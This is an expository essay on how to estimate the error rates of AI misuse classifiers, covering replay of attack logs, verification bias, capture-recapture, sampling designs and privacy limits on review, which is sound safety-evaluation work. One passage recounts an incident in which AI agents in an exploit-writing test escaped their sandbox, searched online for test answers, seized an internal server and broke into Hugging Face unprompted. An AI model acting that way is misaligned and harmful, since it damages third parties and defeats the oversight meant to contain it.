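Once a company has the logs of a confirmed attack, it can replay them through its current classifier. The tester feeds in the messages in their original order, so that later evidence can't affect earlier results, and keeps the threshold used in live operation. The tester then compares the time of the first flag with the time when the attacker first received useful help, because a flag on the last day of a three-week attack counts as a detection but prevents very little.

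A text log doesn't contain the model's internal activations, so to test an activation classifier, the tester has to run the old text through the current model to produce them. But the current model might have refused the first request or answered it differently, so the rest of the conversation might never have happened.

The choice of cases can also make a better classifier look worse. For example, an old classifier might catch 100 of 200 attackers and a new one 140, with 80 caught by both. If the company knows only about the 100 that the old classifier caught, replaying those cases gives the new classifier a recall of 80% and the old one 100%. Across all 200 attackers, the new classifier's recall is 70% and the old one's is 50%. A fairer comparison would use cases found without either classifier.

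Like seeded accounts, those cases must stay out of training. This takes planning, because companies such as Anthropic use their investigators' findings to improve their classifiers. A company could set aside some whole campaigns before sharing its findings with the training team. Splitting a campaign's accounts between training and testing would not be enough, since the accounts often share scripts and targets.

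OpenAI used replay after a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could write exploits. It had turned off the production classifiers so the results would reflect the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, AI agents escaped the isolated test environment, searched the internet for the test's answers and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. No human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

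Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face knew an AI agent system was responsible but not which model powered it. On 20 July, while investigating an alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. This matching evidence established who was responsible for the harm that Hugging Face's report had already confirmed.

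OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, based on retrospective testing, it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. According to the technical report, the company's misuse safeguards would have flagged the models' responses in the high-risk ExploitGym tests as unsafe, and a separate system that reviews an agent's actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested.

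These safeguards would probably have made the break-in much less likely. But a flag in a replay doesn't prove they would have prevented it, because a saved log doesn't contain what the agents would have tried after being blocked. These agents were unusually persistent, and OpenAI found that they were more likely to probe their environment the longer they worked.

ExploitGym's tasks are also explicit requests for exploits. A classifier that flagged every such request would pass this replay, but it would also flag sessions in which the agents did exactly what the testers wanted. The result therefore shows that the safeguards detect undisguised exploit development, which is easier than detecting an attacker with a cover story. OpenAI could also replay the same test's sessions in which no agent left its environment and report how often the safeguards flagged them.

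Finally, the success in this one incident, like Dropbox's single red-team attack, is very weak evidence of high recall. A miss would have been more informative because it would have proved that a gap exists.

### Verification bias and the Begg–Greenes correction

Verification bias is most extreme when every investigation starts from the classifier's own flags. If the hypothetical service investigates all 1,080 flagged accounts and no others, it confirms 80 attackers, all of whom the classifier caught, so recall appears to be 100%. The false positive rate also appears to be 100%, because every benign account investigated had been flagged. Of the three metrics, only precision, at 7%, is correct.

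Medical researchers face this problem when doctors order a biopsy mainly for patients with a positive scan. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983). Instead of counting only the checked cases, it uses them to estimate how many malicious accounts are in the flagged and unflagged groups as a whole. Write F and U for the numbers of flagged and unflagged accounts, and p and q for the share of checked accounts in each group that are malicious:

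Recall = (F × p) / (F × p + U × q)

Suppose investigators check half of the 1,080 flagged accounts and find 40 attackers. They also check a tenth of the 998,920 unflagged accounts and find 2. The uncorrected recall is 40/42, or 95%. Correcting for the share of accounts checked doubles the 40 to 80 and multiplies the 2 by ten to get 20, so the corrected recall is 80/100, or 80%.

The correction assumes that, within each group, investigators are no more likely to check a malicious account than a benign one. Real investigations usually break this assumption, since investigators look at unflagged accounts that someone has given them a reason to check. If outside tips lead them to 500 unflagged accounts and 10 prove malicious, the formula treats those 500 as typical and estimates that 2% of all unflagged accounts, almost 20,000, are malicious. This puts recall at 0.4%.

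A company could treat accounts with and without tips as separate groups. It would then count the 10 attackers correctly, but it would know nothing about the unflagged accounts without tips unless it also checked a random sample of them.

### Estimating missed attackers from two routes

Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can be used to estimate the number of attackers when they are detected in two ways.

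Suppose the hypothetical service's classifier leads to 80 confirmed accounts, outside reports name 20, and 16 accounts appear in both groups. The classifier caught 16 of the 20 attackers that outsiders found. If those 20 are typical, it caught 80% of all attackers, so the total is:

Total attackers = 80 × 20 / 16 = 100

The classifier alone identified 64 accounts, outside reports alone identified 4, and both identified another 16, so the company knows of 84. The estimate implies that there are 16 more attackers whom neither identified.

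The recall estimate is 16/20, so its uncertainty depends on the 20 outside reports. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, which implies between 87 and 137 attackers. Confirming more of the classifier's own flags would not narrow the interval.

The method also assumes that an attacker whom the classifier catches is no more likely than any other to appear in an outside report. Conspicuous attackers break this assumption because they are easier to find by both routes:

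| Attackers | True number | Found by classifier | Named in outside reports | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 60 | 60 | 18 | 18 |
| Quiet | 40 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 20 | 19 |

With an overlap of 19, the estimated total falls to 80 × 20 / 19, or about 84, and recall appears to be 95% instead of 80%. The classifier misses half of the quiet attackers, but outsiders rarely find them, so these misses hardly affect the estimate.

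If the company could tell conspicuous attackers from quiet ones, it could estimate the number of each separately. It would get 60 conspicuous attackers and 20 × 2 / 1 = 40 quiet ones, which is correct. But the second estimate depends on a single account. If the classifier had happened to catch both of the quiet attackers that outsiders named, the estimate would have been 20, and overall recall would have appeared to be 100%. If it had caught neither, the formula would have divided by zero.

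The bias can also go the other way, making the classifier look worse when its bans work. Suppose quick bans stop half of the 16 shared attackers before they reach a victim. Outside reports then include only 12 accounts, 8 of which the classifier caught, so its recall appears to be 67%.

Outside reports usually describe servers and malware, so companies also have to match them to accounts on their own service. This is easier for accounts they have already investigated. Suppose outsiders describe 30 attackers who used the service, and the classifier caught 24 of them. If investigators can match 20 of those 24 but only 2 of the 6 it missed, recall appears to be 20/22, or 91%, when it is actually 24/30, or 80%.

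Information sharing creates a similar error. OpenAI and Anthropic both pass evidence from their investigations to other organisations. If a security firm publishes a report based on that evidence, counting it as a separate discovery inflates the overlap. The company should count an outside report only if the firm found the attacker without the company's help.

### Late confirmation and labels that change

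Confirmation can take months, and it usually takes longest for the attackers a classifier missed, because nobody at the company is looking for them. Suppose that by the end of February, a company has confirmed 42 attackers among the accounts opened in January, and its classifier flagged 40 of them (95%). By December, slower investigations and outside reports have raised the total to 52, and the classifier flagged 42 of them (81%).

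A new classifier therefore tends to look better than the one it replaced. If the company launches a new version in November and compares the two at the end of December, the new one might score 95% and the old one 81% even if they are equally good. The company should score each version after the same delay, such as six months after the accounts opened, and publish that delay with the result.

The label on a single event can change too. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. A tester scoring the June alert the day after it arrived might well have called it a false positive, though by the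 following week it was plainly a true positive.

Labels can change from malicious to benign as well. The ShinyHunters attackers used one stolen API key, a code that gives software access to a customer's account, for about three weeks. The customer was a victim, but the activity appeared to come from them. The company should label the attackers' requests malicious but not the customer's earlier work. If it labelled the whole account malicious, it would count the classifier as wrong for not flagging legitimate requests.

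Evidence of innocence can also be incomplete. According to Anthropic, one of the attackers claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies they had broken into and extorted. A reviewer who saw only the payments might have cleared the account. Test sets should therefore include the date of each label and the evidence for it, and testers should rescore old results when a label changes.

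## Estimating error rates from samples of live traffic

Confirmed cases leave out attackers nobody has noticed. Live traffic includes them, along with all the benign users a classifier might wrongly flag, so a random sample of it should show how the classifier performs in actual use. But a sample small enough to label may contain no attackers.

### The flag rate as a ceiling on false positives

The flag rate is the share of all cases that the classifier flags. With g for the flag rate and b, r and f for the base rate, recall and false positive rate:

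g = r × b + f × (1 − b)

If recall is at least as high as the false positive rate, as it is for any classifier that does no worse than chance, then f cannot be higher than g. A company can therefore treat all its traffic as benign, count the flags and get a ceiling on the false positive rate without reading a single conversation. Since recall cannot exceed 100%, there is also a floor:

(g − b) / (1 − b) ≤ f ≤ g

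The hypothetical service flags 1,080 of its million accounts, or 0.108%. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, the false positive rate must be between 0.098% and 0.108%. The upper bound is a good estimate of the true rate, 0.1%, because malicious accounts are much rarer than flagged ones.

The ceiling is less useful for a very precise classifier. With 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.0009%, which gave 90% precision, the service would flag 89 accounts in a million. The ceiling would be 0.0089%, about ten times the true false positive rate, because most flags would be correct. It would also be looser if misuse meant requesting restricted content rather than being an attacker, since many honest professionals request it.

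Blocking can inflate the flag rate, because a user whose request fails may send it again. A company can avoid this with a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores real traffic but has no effect on what users receive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, so its false positive rate was at most about one query in 2,000.

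That system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not cyberattacks. A cyber classifier would probably have a higher flag rate, because harmful cyber requests resemble defensive security work and, to some extent, ordinary coding. Kramár and colleagues made this point about Gemini, and they too counted redacted user traffic as benign.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for an earlier system, but their rate is per query and the earlier one is per conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the source of the earlier figure, classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. If each conversation had eight queries and the flags were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would mean that about 0.4% of conversations contained a flag.

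A fairer comparison is between the four systems for which Cunningham and colleagues report refusal rates on production traffic. The previous generation's design refused 0.073%, two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, and the final one refused 0.050%. The final system refused about a third less than the old design but more than the intermediate ones. It also took the least compute to run and had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities in red-teaming. The red-teaming result matters because a low refusal rate doesn't show that a classifier is good without some evidence about recall.

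These results also show why a company should measure the flag rate on its own traffic. For the old design and the first intermediate one, the researchers had set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, but the rates on Claude's traffic were lower. Tehabsim and colleagues saw rates rise when they moved from curated prompts to real ones, although their thresholds carried over better between two collections of real prompts. When they removed WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak, the false positive rates hardly changed, which suggests that a few attacks in a benign sample have little effect on this kind of estimate.

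Anthropic's figure of 5% of sessions flagged for all topics together is too high to be much use as a ceiling on the false positive rate of Fable 5's cyber classifier. A separate flag rate for each topic would be more informative, and Anthropic could publish it without reading any more conversations.

### Why recall is harder to estimate than precision

To estimate precision, reviewers only need to label flagged accounts. Suppose they label a random 300 of the 1,080 flagged accounts and find 22 attackers. Precision is then about 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 11%. At five minutes an account, labelling the sample takes 25 hours, compared with 90 hours for all 1,080.

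The missed attackers are among the other 998,920 accounts. Suppose reviewers spend more than 400 hours reading a random 5,000 of these and find no misuse. By the rule of three, up to 0.06% of unflagged accounts could still be malicious, which is about 600 accounts. Since the classifier caught 80 attackers, its recall could be anywhere from 80/680, or about 12%, to 100%.

The classifier's true recall is 80%, but no sample of 5,000 accounts can produce an estimate near that. The sample has a 90% chance of containing none of the 20 attackers the classifier missed, which would give an estimated recall of 100%. If it contains one, that account represents about 200 missed attackers, and the estimate drops to 29%.

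To show that recall is above 50%, reviewers would have to read about 37,500 unflagged accounts without finding an attacker. If the pool contained 20 missed attackers, they would more likely than not find at least one. These estimates assume perfect labels. Reviewers with 99% specificity would wrongly mark about 50 of the original 5,000 accounts as malicious.

Simple random sampling works better when violations are more common. For *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020), Facebook had reviewers label a sample of the content people saw, and estimated that 10 to 11 views in every 10,000 included hate speech. A sample of 100,000 views would contain about 100 examples of hate speech, ten times the number of attackers in a sample of 100,000 accounts. A post also takes much less time to judge than an account.

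### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, so reviewers can concentrate on accounts that were nearly flagged. In stratified sampling, the company divides the unflagged accounts into bands by score and samples each band separately. If a band has N accounts, and reviewers read n of them and find m malicious, then:

Estimated misses = sum over all bands of N × m / n

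Suppose 10,000 of the hypothetical service's accounts scored just below the threshold, and this band contains 15 of the 20 misses. Reviewing all 10,000 accounts takes about 830 hours and finds all 15. The table shows what the company can conclude from this review and from a random sample of accounts below the band.

| Unflagged accounts reviewed | Misuse found | Possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5,000 from all bands | 0 | 12% to 100% |
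| All 10,000 near the threshold | 15 | Almost 0% to 84% |
| All 10,000 near the threshold and a random 5,000 below | 15 | 12% to 84% |

Reading the band lowers the upper limit, because the company now knows of 95 attackers and the classifier caught 80 of them. But it doesn't show how many attackers are among the 988,920 accounts below the band. Even after reviewers read 5,000 of those accounts and find nothing, up to about 590 could be malicious. The lower limit is still 12%, although reviewers have done three times as much work as in the first row.

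Attackers in the band just below the threshold are also the easiest misses to fix, since a slightly lower threshold would catch them. But an attacker with a convincing cover story could score as low as a student doing homework. To find such attackers, the company needs to form bands from evidence other than the score, such as an account's links to suspicious servers or reports from outsiders.

### Importance sampling and inverse-probability weights

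Importance sampling gives each account its own chance of review. If an account has a chance π of selection, it represents 1/π accounts in the estimate. An attacker selected with a chance of one in two counts as two attackers, and one selected with a chance of one in 200 counts as 200. Horvitz and Thompson described this kind of weighting in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement from a Finite Universe* (1952). The estimate of recall is:

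Recall = (sum of 1/π over flagged attackers found) / (sum of 1/π over all attackers found)

The weights prevent the extra attention to suspicious accounts from biasing the estimated number of attackers. But an estimate that is correct on average can still be badly wrong in any one study. Suppose the company reviews half of the accounts in the near-threshold band and one in 200 of the accounts below it, where the classifier missed five attackers. There is a 97.5% chance that the sample from below the band contains none of the five, in which case the estimate leaves them out. Otherwise, the sample probably contains one, which the estimate counts as 200.

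For a fixed number of reviews, the best way to estimate the number of misses is to make each account's chance of review proportional to the square root of its probability of being malicious, which improves the estimate somewhat. An account in the band is about 300 times as likely to be malicious as one below it, so it should have about 17 times the chance of review. Of 5,000 reviews, about 740 would then be in the band and 4,260 below it.

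This allocation makes sense because most of the uncertainty comes from scores below the band, even though most of the misses are in it. Misses in the band are easy to count accurately, while each one found below it represents over 200 accounts. The design reduces the standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary between samples, from 63 misses with random sampling to 37, which is still more than the true number of misses, 20. To reduce it to 5, reviewers would need to read the whole band and a sixth of the accounts below it, about 175,000 accounts in all.

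*Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) compares two ways of choosing cases to label. In ordinary importance sampling, the tester makes a series of weighted draws and may draw the same case twice. In Poisson sampling, each case has its own independent chance of entering the sample, so no case can appear twice. The paper shows, in theory and in experiments, that Poisson sampling gives better estimates. A company can switch to it without labeling more cases.

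### Adaptive sampling for recall and the F-measure

The best sample depends on the measure. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* treats precision, recall and F1 as members of one family, called F-measures:

F(α) = TP / (α × (TP + FP) + (1 − α) × (TP + FN))

An α of 1 gives precision, 0 gives recall, and 1/2 gives F1. A tester can choose which cases to label so that the estimate of F1 is as accurate as possible, then use the same labels to estimate precision and recall, though the sample will not be ideal for either.

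In an adaptive method, the tester starts with a rough model of which cases are positive, labels a few cases, updates the model and uses it to choose the next ones. Each label is weighted by its chance of selection at the time, so the changes do not bias the estimate in large samples. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) presents such a framework for data with as few as one positive per million negatives. With the same number of labels, its estimates had a lower average squared error than those of the best existing methods.

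An earlier paper by Marchant and Rubinstein, *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017), reported that adaptive sampling needed up to 83% fewer labels for the same accuracy. The task was to find records that refer to the same person or thing, such as two entries for one customer. The savings could be much smaller for cyber misuse because attackers try to look like ordinary users, a problem that doesn't arise with duplicate records.

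An adaptive sampler can make this problem worse. If low-scoring accounts look harmless in the first few hundred labels, the sampler will stop choosing them, and the estimate will look more certain than it is. The company should set a minimum chance of review for every account. But if that minimum is one in 10,000, a single attacker found at that rate counts as 10,000 attackers, and estimated recall drops sharply.

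### Combining model labels with expert labels

An AI model can label every unflagged account, although it will make mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how a small set of expert labels can correct for them. Experts label a random sample that the model has also labelled, and the estimate is:

Share malicious = (average model label over all accounts) + (average of expert label minus model label over the sample)

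Each label is 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. The second term removes the model's bias, so the method is valid even if the model is poor, but it requires accurate expert labels and a random sample.

A poor model can nevertheless make the estimate less precise. Suppose a model marks 2,000 of the hypothetical service's unflagged accounts as malicious, including 15 of the 20 misses, and experts label a random sample of 5,000 unflagged accounts. The sample will contain about ten of the model's false positives, but it could easily contain six or fourteen, and each one changes the estimate by 200 accounts. The standard error is about 630 misses, ten times what it would be with the expert labels alone.

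*PPI++* (2023), by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, solves this problem by giving the model's labels less weight when they are less useful. With the best weight, and far more model labels than expert ones, the estimate's variance is (1 − ρ²) times what it would be with expert labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of labels. When misuse is rare, ρ² is roughly the labelling model's precision multiplied by its recall. Here ρ² is about 0.75% × 75%, or 0.6%, so the model saves the experts almost no work.

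To halve the number of expert labels, the model would need precision and recall of about 71% each on unflagged accounts. A company with a model that accurate should probably use it as its classifier. Automatic labels for harmful content can be much less precise. In a manual audit by Tehabsim and colleagues, only 3 of 40 answers that an automated benchmark counted as harmful met a stricter test of whether they would help someone do harm.

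The method is more useful for precision. Suppose a labelling model marks 128 of the 1,080 flagged accounts as malicious, 64 of them correctly. Experts would then need to label about 215 flagged accounts, rather than 300, to estimate precision equally well. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau et al., 2024) reports similar savings. In its experiments with GPT-4, model labels increased the effective number of human labels by up to 50%. Those experiments compared the quality of AI models, so they did not involve events as rare as missed attacks.

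For recall, it would be better to use the model to decide which accounts the experts read. Reviewing all 2,000 accounts the model marked would take about 170 hours and find 15 misses, compared with 830 hours for the near-threshold band. The other five misses would still be among nearly a million accounts.

### Learning from known attackers and unlabelled accounts

Companies have some confirmed attackers and a huge number of accounts of unknown status. Positive-unlabelled estimation uses these two groups to estimate the total number of attackers, and it does not require any accounts known to be benign. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) gives a simple method.

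The tester trains a model to predict whether an account is in the confirmed group. If the confirmed attackers are a random draw from all attackers, every attacker has the same chance, c, of being in that group. Therefore, for an account with any given features:

Chance of being confirmed = c × chance of being malicious

An account that is certainly malicious should get a score of c. The tester can therefore estimate c by averaging the model's scores on confirmed attackers left out of its training. If there are 30 confirmed attackers and c is 0.3, the estimated total number of malicious accounts is 30/0.3, or 100. Recall is easier to estimate because, under the same assumption, it is the share of confirmed attackers that the classifier flagged.

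But conspicuous attackers are easier to find, so confirmed attackers are not a random sample of all attackers. In the capture-recapture example, the classifier caught all 60 conspicuous attackers and 20 of the 40 quiet ones. If all 30 confirmed attackers are conspicuous, half of the accounts that resemble them are confirmed. The method then estimates c as 0.5 and the total as 60, which omits the 40 quiet attackers. As a result, recall appears to be 100% instead of 80%.

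Dual use causes an error in the other direction. The method assumes that every account with the features of confirmed attackers is malicious. If 60 honest penetration testers look exactly like the conspicuous attackers, the group contains 120 accounts, of which only 30 are confirmed. The estimate of c falls to 0.25, and the estimated total rises to 120. The company could not detect either error from the data, because it does not know the true status of the unconfirmed accounts.

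More complicated versions let the chance of confirmation depend on features the company can observe, such as account type. They still need an estimate of that chance for quiet attackers, and a company that has never confirmed a quiet attacker has no basis for estimating it.

### Accounts that reviewers may not read

All these sampling methods assume that reviewers can open any account they select, but privacy rules may prevent this. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes rules for business customers who previously had zero data retention, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or the model's answers. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept both for 30 days when these customers use its most capable models, although some customers are exempt. No employee can read this data by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled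 process, for example after an automated system flags something.

This arrangement is much better for estimating precision than recall. Reviewers can read flagged conversations, but the policy does not mention random checks of unflagged ones. Anthropic also deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If a victim reports an attack three months later, the conversations the classifier missed will usually be gone, though those it flagged may still exist.

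OpenAI's staff see even less, because they do not receive zero-retention customers' content even when a system flags it, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). A new system, which OpenAI was testing with early customers in August, looks for patterns across several interactions and sends the company only the type and severity of a problem. OpenAI can count these alerts and calculate a flag rate, but it cannot check whether they are correct unless a customer chooses to share more. Customers who appeal are likely to have an innocent explanation, so precision measured on appeals would be too low.

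Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a different option, still in development, for businesses. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, and automated systems send flags to the customer's staff, so Anthropic's employees do not have to review anything. The customer's security team may be better placed to label a flag, since it can find out whether an employee had permission to attack a server. But a malicious customer would be judging its own conduct. Honest customers could report how many flags were correct without sharing any conversations.

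Automated analysis can help a company find classifier errors in conversations that its staff may not read. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system that groups conversations by topic and gives employees summaries instead of the original text. The company compared these groups with its classifiers' decisions and found that the classifiers had missed some harmful translation requests and wrongly flagged some programming questions about security. Such comparisons do not give an error rate.

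Accounts that a company cannot sample can add more uncertainty to a recall estimate than sampling error does. Suppose the company estimates 80% recall on the accounts it can sample, but half of all attackers use accounts it cannot. Overall recall could be anywhere from 40%, if the classifier catches none of the attackers on those accounts, to 90%, if it catches all of them. A larger sample of the accounts it can reach would not narrow this range.

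### Traffic and policies that change during a study

A study of rare events may need months of traffic, and the classifier may change in that time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which reduced switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. If the flag rate had been 1% before the change, it would have fallen to about 0.15%. A month-long study with the change in the middle would have reported an average of roughly 0.6%, which matches neither version's rate.

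Cyber classifiers can change just as quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's original classifier after the model had been public for only three days, so a study of that classifier's recall would have had three days of public traffic to sample.

Traffic also changes over time. Cunningham and colleagues measured their flag rate in December, when many students and office workers are on holiday, so the rate could be different in term time. Attacks may also come in bursts. If one group opens 40 accounts in March and none in April, equally careful studies of the two months could give very different estimates of recall.

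To limit these problems, a company should record the classifier's version and score with each sampled case, and have experts label all the cases under the same dated policy. If its retention rules allow, it can then run a new version on the same stored traffic. But old traffic cannot show how attackers would adapt to the new version.

Comparing the recall of two classifier versions on the same traffic is much easier than measuring the recall of either one, because reviewers only have to label the accounts that at least one version flagged. Recall is the number of attackers caught divided by the total number of attackers. That total is the same for both versions, so the ratio of their recalls is the ratio of the numbers they caught. Suppose reviewers find 74 attackers caught by both versions, 6 caught only by the old one and 12 caught only by the new one. The old version caught 80 and the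 new one 86, so the new version's recall is 7.5% higher in relative terms, however many attackers both missed. The same labels show that the old version missed at least 12 attackers, so its recall is at most 80/92, or 87%.
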